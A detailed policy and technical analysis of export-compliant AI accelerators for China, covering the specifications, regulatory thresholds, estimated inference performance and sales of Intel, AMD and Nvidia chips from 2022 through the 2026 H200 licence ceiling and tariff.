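Their argument about software is better, but its strength depends on the aim of the controls. Efficient training methods reduce the number of chips that a model requires. If the aim is to keep China from ever training a model of a fixed ability, such methods will eventually defeat any threshold that leaves a usable chip on sale. If the aim is to keep American developers ahead, they help China much less, because the same methods also work on H100s. Microsoft wrote the software that Tencent used to split its model across chips, and Google introduced the 16-bit format.

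To narrow the gap, software would have to exploit something the H20 has and faster chips lack, perhaps extra memory. Developers often save memory in training by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can add about a third to the arithmetic. If the H20's extra 16 GB made this unnecessary, while an H100 still had to recalculate everything, the H100's 6.7-fold lead in peak speed would shrink to an effective fivefold lead.

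## AMD's MI308 and MI309 and Intel's Gaudi chips for China

AMD and Intel had to meet the same thresholds as Nvidia and made much the same sacrifices. Under the 2022 test, Intel slowed the Gaudi 2's links to other chips but not its arithmetic. After the 2023 test dropped the link condition, both companies designed chips with much slower arithmetic. Some of these chips had better specifications than the Nvidia products they competed with, but Nvidia far outsold both companies in China.

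### Gaudi 2: three fewer ports

Gaudi chips exchange data over Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks. The regular Gaudi 2 has 24 ports of 100 gigabits per second each, according to Intel's *HL-225H Datasheet* (2023). The version for China, the HL-225B, has 21, and Intel says in its datasheet that this version complies with the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules.

The count of 21 ports follows from the 2022 limit of 600 GB/s on the combined bandwidth of a chip's links. A 100-gigabit port carries 12.5 GB/s in each direction, or 25 GB/s in total, and the server slot adds 64 GB/s.

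| Ports | Ethernet (GB/s) | Ethernet and server slot (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 600 | 664 |
| 22 | 550 | 614 |
| 21 | 525 | 589 |

Intel therefore kept as many ports as the rule allowed. The chip's computing performance was well over the other limit of 4,800, since 432 TFLOPS at 16 bits gives a score of 6,912.

The missing ports mattered mainly for traffic between servers. In a server with eight chips, 21 ports give each chip three direct connections to each of the other seven. Intel's later Gaudi 3 servers use this layout and reserve each chip's remaining three ports for connections to other servers. The HL-225B has no ports left for this, so Intel directs buyers in its datasheet to connect servers through the server slot and a separate network card. The slot carries 32 GB/s in each direction, compared with 37.5 GB/s for three Ethernet ports, and it also carries traffic between the chip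 and the server's main processor. If regular Gaudi 2 servers used the same layout, the missing ports would not have affected tensor parallelism within a server.

Intel's cut was milder than Nvidia's. Nvidia's A800, which went on sale in November 2022, was weaker than the Chinese Gaudi 2 in all four resources.

| | A800 SXM | Gaudi 2 for China |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 312 | 432 |
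| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.04 | 2.4 |
| Links between chips (GB/s) | 400 | 525 |

The H800 had more than twice the Gaudi's arithmetic speed, but its links were slower and it had less memory.

Intel launched the chip in China on 11 July 2023, and the server makers Inspur, H3C and xFusion were expected to build it into their products, according to TechNode's *Intel launches Habana Gaudi 2 deep learning accelerator card for Chinese market* (2023). The new rule followed 15 weeks later and dropped the link condition, so the chip's score of 6,912 was far too high even with three ports removed. 3DTested's *Intel's China-optimized AI processors purportedly move closer to launch* describes another variant, the Gaudi2C, that appeared in Linux driver code, but the code does not show how it differs from the others or whether Intel meant it for China.

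### Gaudi 3: the same memory at half the power

Intel's next chip, the Gaudi 3, was much further over the limit. Intel (2024) lists the uncapped version at 1,835 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which makes its TPP 29,360, almost twice the H100's. The same white paper lists two versions for China, the HL-328 module, planned for release in June 2024, and the HL-388 card, planned for September.

| | Uncapped module | HL-328 | Uncapped card | HL-388 |
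|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power (W) | 900 | 450 | 600 | 450 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| On-chip cache (MB) | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Intel did not disclose the arithmetic speed of either version, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China* points out. Their power figures are a poor guide to that speed. The H20, for example, draws 57% as much power as the H100 but has only 15% of its arithmetic speed, because memory and links use power too.

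The rule itself gives a better estimate. TechNode's *Intel reveals modified-for-China Gaudi 3 AI chips with a 92% performance drop* (2024) cites the technology site The Register's estimate that the chips might have to lose about 92% of their AI performance. That would leave roughly 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits and a TPP of 2,400, the most a chip with 750 to 1,500 mm² of advanced logic can have without requiring a licence or a notice.

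Gaudi 3 has two large dies, so the true limit may be a little higher. Two dies the size of the H100's would cover 1,628 mm², which allows a TPP of just under 2,605, or 163 TFLOPS. Intel could have gone up to almost 300 TFLOPS if it was willing to notify the Bureau and wait for its answer. The loss was therefore between 84 and 92%, unless Intel cut more than it had to.

At 150 TFLOPS, the HL-328 would have closely matched the H20 at 16 bits, with slightly less memory bandwidth and a third more memory. It would probably have been much slower than the H20 at 8 bits. Unlike most accelerators, the uncapped Gaudi 3 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so its 16-bit speed determines its TPP. If Intel slowed both formats equally, the HL-328 had about 150 TFLOPS at 8 bits, half the H20's 296. With 8-bit weights, arithmetic would then start to limit decode at about 20 requests per batch, compared with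 37 on the H20.

The compute cap would severely limit throughput in large batches. Intel projected that four uncapped Gaudi 3 chips would serve Llama 70B to 1,024 users at once at 16,128 tokens per second, compared with 10,872 for four H100s with a smaller batch. At two operations per weight for each token, the Gaudi rate requires about 564 TFLOPS from each chip. Four chips capped at 150 TFLOPS each could produce at most about 4,300 tokens per second, however much memory they had.

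Intel's white paper gives only planned dates, so it doesn't show that either chip shipped. According to TechInsights' *Gaudi 3 Competes On Inference Efficiency*, Intel expected only $500 million in worldwide Gaudi 3 sales in 2024.

### The MI309: still too powerful

AMD's MI300X competes with the H100. It has 192 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 5.3 TB/s, and each chip has seven links of 128 GB/s to its neighbours, according to AMD. The company advertises up to 5.2 petaflops at 8 bits with sparsity, so the dense speed is about 2,600 TFLOPS:

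TPP = 2,600 × 8 = 20,800

That is 31% more than the H100's TPP and more than four times the limit of 4,800.

AMD designed a slower AI chip for China and hoped the Commerce Department would allow its sale. In March 2024, Hawkins (2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials had told AMD the chip was still too powerful to sell without a licence. The South China Morning Post's *US blocks AMD from selling AI chip tailored for China without licence* identifies the chip as the MI309.

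The threshold that the MI309 crossed does not appear in the reports. AMD may have aimed for the notice tier, which allows a TPP of almost 4,800 but gives the Bureau a chance to object. In later filings, AMD mentions such notices as part of its dealings with the Bureau. Nvidia had avoided the risk of an objection by keeping its three chips just below that tier.

AMD had a reason to aim for a higher TPP because the MI300X contains a lot of silicon. Its eight compute dies sit on larger dies that hold cache and connections. Both kinds use FinFET transistors, which are non-planar, so both count towards the area in the performance density test. Above 1,500 mm², a chip falls outside the control if its TPP is below 1.6 times its counted area. With 2,000 mm² of counted silicon, AMD could have sold a chip with a TPP of just under 3,200 without giving notice, a third more than the limit for the H20's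 single die.

### The MI308 compared with the MI300X

AMD did sell the MI308 in China. The chip needed no special licence until April 2025, so it must have stayed below the thresholds or passed the notice procedure, either of which means its TPP was below 4,800. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) names the chip but gives no specifications, so the thresholds are the best guide to its speed.

| | MI300X | MI308, if TPP is 2,400 | MI308, if TPP is 4,800 |
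|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 2,600 | 300 | 600 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 1,300 | 150 | 300 |
| Share of the MI300X's speed | 100% | 12% | 23% |
| Compute units needed at full clock speed | 304 | 35 | 70 |

(A compute unit is AMD's equivalent of one of Nvidia's cores. The MI308 may well have more of them than the table suggests, running more slowly.)

AMD probably kept the MI300X's memory in the MI308, though this is an inference rather than a published specification. AMD had no reason to cut memory under the 2023 export test, and Nvidia and Intel both kept or increased the memory on their own chips for China. The licence requirement of April 2025 also suggests this, since the US government was by then restricting memory bandwidth and the new limits covered the MI308.

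If it is right, the MI308 would have been a strong chip for inference. Take the model with 70 billion 8-bit weights used earlier for the H20, running on a single chip with as many requests as fit in memory. Ignoring padding, these are the highest possible outputs in tokens per second:

| Context per request | H20 | MI308, TPP 2,400 | MI308, TPP 4,800 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 800 | 1,390 | 2,050 | 2,500 |
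| 32,768 | 87 | 310 | 310 | 310 |

At the longer context, an MI308 with an eighth of the MI300X's arithmetic speed would run just as fast as the MI300X, because only 11 requests fit in memory and both chips spend the whole step reading weights and caches. The H20 has room for only two such requests, which explains most of its deficit.

At the shorter context, the slower of the two possible MI308s would have enough memory for 90 requests but would reach its arithmetic limit at 28. Each request beyond that would lengthen the step without raising output. Prefill for an 8,000-token prompt would take 3.7 seconds, about the same as on an H20 and nearly nine times as long as on an MI300X.

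All these figures are theoretical limits. Measured results from the H20 show how far software can fall short of such limits, but they cannot be applied to the MI308 because AMD's chips run different software.

### The charge, the licences and the sales

In April 2025, the United States began requiring a licence for the MI308. AMD announced on 16 April that this could cost it up to about $800 million in inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, and it booked roughly that amount in the second quarter (AMD, 2025). The charge left its data center business with an operating loss of $155 million instead of a profit of about $645 million.

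The $800 million was the cost of chips and orders that AMD no longer expected to use, although SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as lost sales. The sales AMD would have made from those chips were an additional loss. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the restrictions had "effectively eliminated" MI308 sales to China.

The government changed its position in July, but AMD's license applications were still under review in early August, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Officials said that month that they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed MI308 sales. A year later, the government had not published a regulation establishing this arrangement, according to AMD's quarterly report of August 2026.

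Licences did not bring immediate sales. AMD had no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter of 2025. TrendForce reported that Su said in November that AMD had received some licences and had some partly finished chips on hand, but was still assessing demand. AMD began shipping at the end of the year.

| Quarter | MI308 sales to China | AMD's data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | none | $4.3 billion |
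| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | $5.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $100 million (forecast) | $5.8 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | no separate figure | $6.7 billion |

AMD also reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge in the fourth quarter, because it could now sell chips it had written off (AMD, 2026). That left a net charge of $440 million for 2025.

A rough estimate from AMD's accounts puts its gross margin on fourth-quarter MI308 sales at about 18%, compared with 55% for the rest of the company. AMD calculates that the MI308 sales and the reversal together added $430 million to its gross profit that quarter. Subtracting the $360 million reversal leaves $70 million on $390 million of sales. AMD may have sold the chips cheaply or had extra costs, but the accounts don't show which.

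If the forecast for early 2026 was accurate, AMD sold about $490 million of MI308s in the two quarters after shipments resumed. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, AMD attributed the growth of its data center business to server processors and AI chips in general, without mentioning the MI308. Data center revenue had grown to $8.5 billion by the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), so even another quarter with $390 million in MI308 sales would have made up less than 5% of it.

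According to AMD's August filing, further sales depend on customer demand, Chinese import controls and licences. The company also holds licences for the faster MI325X, but in August it did not yet know whether China would let any in.

### Why AMD and Intel sold less

Hardware explains little of AMD's and Intel's gap with Nvidia. The Chinese Gaudi 2 beat the A800 on every specification that matters for AI, and the MI308 probably had twice the H20's memory. The HL-328 was probably weak at 8-bit computation, which would have hurt its performance on models such as DeepSeek's, but Intel was already far behind before that chip was due.

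Supply wasn't AMD's main problem either, at least from 2025. AMD had chips to sell that year, as shown by the $800 million in stock and orders it had to write off. When it had licences and partly finished chips later in the year, Su still described demand as the open question.

Software was an obstacle to switching from Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market* argued that companies were unlikely to move their existing Nvidia applications to Gaudi, so they would keep buying from Nvidia. Intel promised that developers could move their models with minimal code changes. That may be true of ordinary models written in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, but it isn't true of the code that got the most out of compliant chips. DeepSeek wrote its communication routines in Nvidia's own instruction language, and Ant Group built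 its H20 software around Nvidia's matrix instructions. Both companies would have had to rewrite that code for a Gaudi or an MI308.

But software cannot fully explain AMD's case, because buyers outside China, such as Microsoft and Meta, faced the same difficulties in switching and still bought its AI chips in large numbers.

Chinese buyers had no assurance that they could keep buying these chips. Moving to a new kind of chip costs money at the start and pays off over several years of purchases. Intel's Gaudi 2 was on the market for 15 weeks before the rules changed, officials stopped the MI309 before AMD could sell it freely, and the MI308 was cut off in April 2025. Nvidia's customers faced the same rule changes, but code written for the H800 would generally run on the H20, even if it needed tuning. A buyer that had rewritten its software for Gaudi 2 had no replacement chip that could run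 it until mid-2024 at the earliest.

Timing and software problems made each other worse. For Intel, software and a small customer base were probably the larger problem, since it expected only $500 million from Gaudi 3 worldwide. For AMD, export licensing seems to have mattered more. DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) reports that AMD's strategy in China now centres on AI PCs, chips for devices outside data centers, and partnerships with developers and universities.

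## Chips designed after the 2025 limits on memory bandwidth

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 export test limited memory bandwidth. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's MI308 came under a similar requirement, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and orders (NVIDIA, 2025).

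The requirement applies to China and to other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The government told Nvidia on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a passage of the filing that TipRanks quotes.

### The evidence for the limits

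The government notified companies individually and published no thresholds. The only known figures come from Intel, which reportedly told Chinese clients that a chip would need a licence if it reached any of these:

- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth;
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output;
- 1,700 GB/s for the two together.

These figures come from a single Financial Times report. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* and TrendForce both took the figures from that report, so neither is independent confirmation. The figures also don't fit well with Nvidia's filing, which, read literally, puts the memory bandwidth limit at 4,000 GB/s, the H20's own bandwidth and almost three times Intel's figure.

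Nvidia has since designed two cards that China can buy without a licence, and they are better evidence of the memory bandwidth limit. Both have a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, and Nvidia would have had little reason to stop there if anything under 4,000 GB/s were allowed. The 1,400 GB/s limit is therefore fairly certain. There is no similar evidence for the other two limits, and it isn't clear whether the government counts input and output in one direction or both.

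The H20 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 128 GB/s from its server slot. Assuming that the input and output limit counts both, as it did in 2022, the total of 1,028 GB/s is under that limit, and the H20 exceeds only the memory and combined limits. The combined limit forces designers to choose between memory bandwidth and links. A chip that kept all the H20's links could have no more than 672 GB/s of memory bandwidth, less than the L20 has. A chip with 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth has about 300 GB/s left for input and output. The L20 and L2 are well below all three limits.

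### The plan for an H20 with less memory

Nvidia first responded by planning a weaker H20. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* relays a May 2025 Reuters report that the new version would have less memory and come out by July, and that Nvidia had already told its main cloud customers in China about it.

No specifications came out, but the H20's design gives an idea of what was possible. Each of its six HBM stacks seems to provide about 0.67 TB/s, so only two would fit under 1.4 TB/s. Two stacks hold 32 GB, or 47 GB if they are the larger ones from the 141 GB version. A model with 70 GB of weights would then need two or three chips instead of one, and the combined limit would leave only about 230 GB/s of NVLink to connect them. (Nvidia could also have kept all six stacks and run them at a third of their speed, but that would have wasted expensive memory.)

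In late July, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow sales of the original H20 after all (Fortune, 2025), which left little reason to build the weaker version.

### The RTX 6000D: graphics memory instead of HBM

The chip Nvidia did release was the RTX 6000D, also called the RTX Pro 6000D. It is a cut-down version of the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia had planned to use HBM in its new card for China but switched to GDDR7, the latest ordinary graphics memory, after the April limits, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025).

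Switching away from HBM makes sense under a bandwidth limit because HBM's main advantage is speed, and a stack or two uses up the allowed 1.4 TB/s. The H20 has 24 GB of memory for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, while the RTX 6000D has 60 GB. The RTX 6000D can therefore offer 84 GB, whereas an H20 with two stacks would have had 32 or 47 GB.

Nvidia has not published formal specifications, as Tom's Hardware notes, so most of the details come from people who took the card apart. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* gives these differences from the uncapped card:

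| | RTX Pro 6000 | RTX 6000D |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 84 |
| Memory chips | 32 | 28 |
| Cores | 24,064 | 19,968 |
| Ordinary 32-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 126 | 97 |

The missing memory chips explain the lower bandwidth. Akamai's datasheet *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* lists 1,597 GB/s for the server version of the RTX Pro 6000. Removing four of the 32 memory chips cuts that by an eighth, to 1,397 GB/s, almost exactly the reported figure. Removing only two would have left about 1,500 GB/s, which is over the limit. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown* supports this explanation because it describes a 448-bit memory connection, seven eighths of a 512-bit one. TrendForce repeats a lower figure of about 1,100 GB/s from another site, which is probably an early estimate.

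The 2023 limits on arithmetic speed also still applied. The RTX 6000D's 97 TFLOPS at 32 bits gives it a TPP of about 3,100. A data-center chip with that TPP would need more than 1,900 mm² of advanced silicon to stay outside the control, over twice the area of the H100. Nvidia must therefore have either notified the Bureau of Industry and Security or relied on the exemption for chips not meant for data centers. Both options are limited to chips with a TPP below 4,800, which is equivalent to 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The RTX 6000D could therefore be up to twice as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, but its actual matrix speed is unknown.

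### How fast the RTX 6000D can generate text

The table below shows the best possible results on a single card for the model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. The last two rows assume that the operator fills the remaining memory with requests that each have 4,096 tokens of context.

| | RTX 6000D | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Decode step, one request | 50 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Tokens per second, one request | 20 | 57 |
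| Memory left for caches | 14 GB | 26 GB |
| Requests that fit | 10 | 19 |
| Tokens per second, full memory | 170 | 800 |

The RTX 6000D generates text for a single user at about a third of the H20's speed. When each chip serves as many requests as its memory can hold, the H20's lead grows to nearly five times, because it reads its memory faster and has room for more requests. But if the RTX 6000D has all the arithmetic speed that the rules allow, it can prefill an 8,000-token prompt in 1.9 seconds, compared with 3.8 on the H20.

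The lack of NVLink slows the RTX 6000D once a model needs several cards. In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-72B runs on eight chips with 100 requests of 4,000 tokens each. Each RTX 6000D takes about 25 ms to read its weights and caches. If the cards exchange data at the server slot's 64 GB/s in each direction, communication adds 7 ms, for a total of about 32 ms. Eight H20s take about 17 ms. The gap is smaller than on a single card because 100 requests are enough to make the H20's slow arithmetic the main limit.

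### Measurements on an L20

These are theoretical ceilings, and published tests of the RTX 6000D are scarce. The closest measurements are for the L20, another export-compliant card with graphics memory and no NVLink. Li (2026), in *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20*, ran Qwen2.5-72B on one L20 with the weights stored at 4 bits, because they would not fit in the card's 48 GB at 8 bits. The prompts were about 512 tokens long, and every answer was 256 tokens.

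| Requests at once | Output tokens per second | 95% of first tokens arrived within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.5 s |
| 8 | 93 | 6 s |
| 10, for 24 hours | 109 | 6.6 s |
| 16 | 127 | 12 s |
| 24 | 121 | 37 s |

In the 24-hour test, the card completed all 36,740 requests. So one L20 can run a model of this size reliably, but the wait for the first token makes it a poor choice for live chat with more than a few users. Li recommends it for work that can wait, such as summarizing documents in bulk.

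The roofline rule predicts these results fairly well. The weights occupy at least 36 GB, so 864 GB/s of bandwidth allows at most 24 tokens per second for one request. Once an answer had started, the card produced almost 17 tokens per second, or about 70% of that maximum. At the same efficiency, an RTX 6000D would produce about 27 and an H20 about 77.

With ten requests, prefill also takes a large share of the time. In Li's tests with longer prompts, the L20 processed roughly 700 prompt tokens per second. At that rate, prefill took up about 30% of the 24-hour run, and the card could do little decoding during that time.

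Even with one request at a time, longer prompts reduced output sharply, to 10 tokens per second with a prompt of 3,875 tokens and 6 with one of 7,514. The main cause is the wait for the first token, which took 11 seconds to arrive and which Li's output figure includes. Slow memory matters less, because the cache for 7,514 tokens is about 2.5 GB and adds only 7% to what the card must read for each token. Longer answers would spread the wait over more tokens and make the fall look smaller. An RTX 6000D with more arithmetic speed would shorten the wait.

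Li is careful about how far the results reach. They cover one model, one 4-bit format and one fixed workload, and the main tests allowed only 1,024 tokens of context per request. Li tested the longer prompts only one at a time. Nor did the study compare the 4-bit model's answers with those of the full-precision version, so it doesn't show how much quality the compression cost. (The card also drew 330 W on average, more than the 275 W that resellers list as its maximum, which is another reason to treat the L20's listed specifications with some caution.)

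One comparison in the study shows how much software matters. Li cites a published result of 45 tokens per second for a card that appears to be the uncapped RTX Pro 6000, tested with the same prompt length, answer length and number of requests. That card has about twice the L20's memory bandwidth but generated text less than half as fast.

### The B30A: half of a B300

Nvidia took the opposite approach with the B30A, which it proposed for China in 2025. The chip would have had one compute die instead of the two in the B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, and about half the computing power, but would have kept HBM and NVLink, according to *Nvidia Readying New Blackwell-Based B30A Chip For China As US Tensions Flare* (Sri, 2025). Briefly's *Nvidia reportedly plotting cut-down B300 for Chinese market* lists roughly 7,000 TFLOPS of dense 4-bit arithmetic, 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth.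 These figures are estimates from press reports, but the chip would far exceed the limits even if they were somewhat wrong.

| | Limit | RTX 6000D | B30A |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,800 | under 4,800 | 28,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,400 | 1,398 | 4,000 |
| Input and output (GB/s) | 1,100 | 128 | about 1,900 |
| Memory, input and output (GB/s) | 1,700 | 1,526 | about 5,900 |

(The last two figures for the B30A assume Blackwell's full NVLink speed of 1,800 GB/s.)

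The B30A would also have failed the 2022 test, and it would have needed more than 4,700 mm² of silicon to get under the 2023 density limit of 5.92. By these figures, the chip could not have met US export controls and Nvidia could have sold it only with a licence, although Tom's Hardware reported in August 2025 that it would comply.

The B30A had the same memory bandwidth as the H20, so at the same number format it would have generated text for a single user no faster. Its arithmetic performance was much higher, with a TPP almost twelve times the H20's and 1.8 times the H100's, which would have made it a strong chip for prefill, large batches and training.

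Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, argue that halving the chip would have achieved very little, because the B30A would reportedly have cost half as much as the B300. A buyer could get the same capability for the same price by buying two. The Bureau had tried to solve this problem in 2023 with a limit on performance density. Two B30As would need more communication than one B300, but NVLink would have kept that overhead low. The argument seems right as long as the price really was half and Nvidia could supply enough chips.

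In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a successor to the H20 was up to the US government, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia gave samples of the B30A to several Chinese customers. In November, the White House told other federal agencies that it would not permit sales of the chip, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), which cited The Information. Huang responded that China could pull ahead in AI, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

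### Demand for the compliant cards

The prospect of the B30A had hurt sales of the RTX 6000D. Demand was lukewarm in September 2025, and some large companies had decided not to order, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Debuts RTX6000D to Weak China Demand* (2025). Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were waiting for H20 deliveries and hoping for the B30A. The RTX 6000D also cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), and buyers found that samples were slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the United States had banned from sale to China but that grey-market dealers sold for less than half the RTX 6000D's price. The RTX 5090 has only 32 GB of memory, however, so it is a worse choice for large models.

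Their reluctance was reasonable, because an $11,000 H20 would generate about three times as much text per dollar as a $7,000 RTX 6000D in the full-memory example. 3DTested's *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000D (B40) Blackwell GPUs* puts the H20's price at $10,000 to $12,000. China's internet regulator then reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy the RTX 6000D, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000D*.

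A year later, the same companies wanted millions of a very similar card. Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500 in September 2026 with 21,760 cores, as many as the RTX 5090 (Lilly, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, 2026). It has 84 GB of memory and 1,398 GB/s of bandwidth (快科技, *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场*, 2026), the same as the RTX 6000D. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million for over $35 billion, according to Reuters (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026).

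The RTX Pro 5500 costs about $11,400, 60% more than the RTX 6000D used to, for similar performance. Chinese technology companies want it mainly for inference. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, attributes their orders to lasting export controls and a worsening shortage of computing power. Buyers also had fewer alternatives by then, as Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 6000D and that card's price in China had doubled.

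Few Chinese buyers will get the card soon. Chinese orders had passed 6 million cards, but Nvidia can make at most 3 million next year for the whole world, partly because it needs manufacturing capacity for its next generation of data-center chips. It told some customers to expect 5 to 10% of what they had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, citing Bloomberg, reported in November that only tens of thousands would arrive over the next few months. The orders probably overstate demand, since buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have good reason to order more than they need.

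## The H200 and the licence ceiling of 2026

In January 2026 the US government set an export limit to fit existing chips, after years in which chipmakers had designed chips to fit its limits. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and AMD could sell the MI325X, for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the MI325X is AMD's successor to the MI300X. Neither was designed to meet export limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into force on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

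### The conditions for a licence

Both chips still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule requires a licence for any data-center chip. Both HBM and ordinary graphics memory count towards the bandwidth ceiling. Exporters must also declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule sets no limit on either.

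Under the volume condition, a company can ship to China at most half as much of a product, measured in total TPP, as it has shipped to US customers for domestic use. If it has shipped one million H200s to those customers, it can ship up to 500,000 to China.

This condition leaves almost no room for a chip designed specially for China, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. BIS also restricts the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. Without that restriction, Nvidia could have designed a chip just under both ceilings, with about a third more arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth than the H200.

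An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment and confirm the declared specifications. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. It must also show that the buyer will keep out military users, including remote ones, and list any remote customers from China and seven other places. Pillsbury calls these requirements onerous and notes a congressman's warning that a worldwide memory shortage could make the condition on American supply hard to meet.

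The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the same H200 for a data center in another country.

### The 25% payment

The January rule contains no payment condition. The payment comes from a tariff that Trump imposed the day before the rule took effect, in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Because the licence policy covers only exports from the United States, a chip made abroad has to enter the country before it can go to China, and the 25% tariff applies when it enters. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose an import tariff.)

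The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups and most other domestic uses, so in practice the tariff seems to fall on chips bound for China, as Pillsbury points out. Importers cannot reclaim the tariff when they re-export the chips, but Pillsbury suggests they might avoid it with a temporary import bond, which allows duty-free entry for testing.

### A ceiling drawn around two products

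The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is also 989 × 16, or 15,824. It fits one of the tariff's two bands, which covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s. The other band is narrower, with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s. It evidently fits the MI325X, which the rule names as a chip under the ceiling.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under the licence ceiling | In a tariff band |
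|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 15,824 | 3,350 | yes | no |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | yes | yes |
| MI300X | 20,918 | 5,300 | yes | no |
| MI325X | 20,800 to 21,000 | 5,800 to 6,200 | yes | yes |
| B30A (proposed) | 28,000 | 4,000 | no | no |

AMD's MI325X is at most 1% under the TPP ceiling, while the H200 is 25% under it and would have fit under a limit of 16,000. BIS therefore seems to have set the ceiling to fit AMD's chip, although its head, Jeffrey Kessler, mentioned only "the sale of the H200" in the agency's press release (BIS, 2026).

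The tariff bands fit the two products even more closely. The older H100 and MI300X are under the licence ceiling, but their memory is too slow for the tariff to apply. (The MI300X's TPP here uses its exact 16-bit peak of 1,307.4 TFLOPS instead of the rounded 1,300 used earlier.)

### The H200 compared with the H20

A Chinese buyer who switched from the H20 to the H200 would gain most in arithmetic speed.

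| | H20 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 148 | 989 | 6.7 |
| Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1 |
| Maximum power (W) | 400 | 700 | 1.75 |

The results for the model with 70 billion 8-bit weights illustrate the effect on inference. They are again the best possible on a single chip, with 4,096 tokens of context per request.

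| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000-token prompt | 3.8 s | 0.57 s |
| Decode step, one request | 17.5 ms | 14.6 ms |
| Requests that fit in memory | 19 | 52 |
| Tokens per second, full memory | 800 | 1,790 |

For a single user, the H200 generates text only 20% faster than the H20. When both chips' memory is full, the H200 produces more than twice as many tokens, mainly because it can hold more requests at once. The 141 GB version of the H20 can hold as many requests as the H200, which would narrow the gap.

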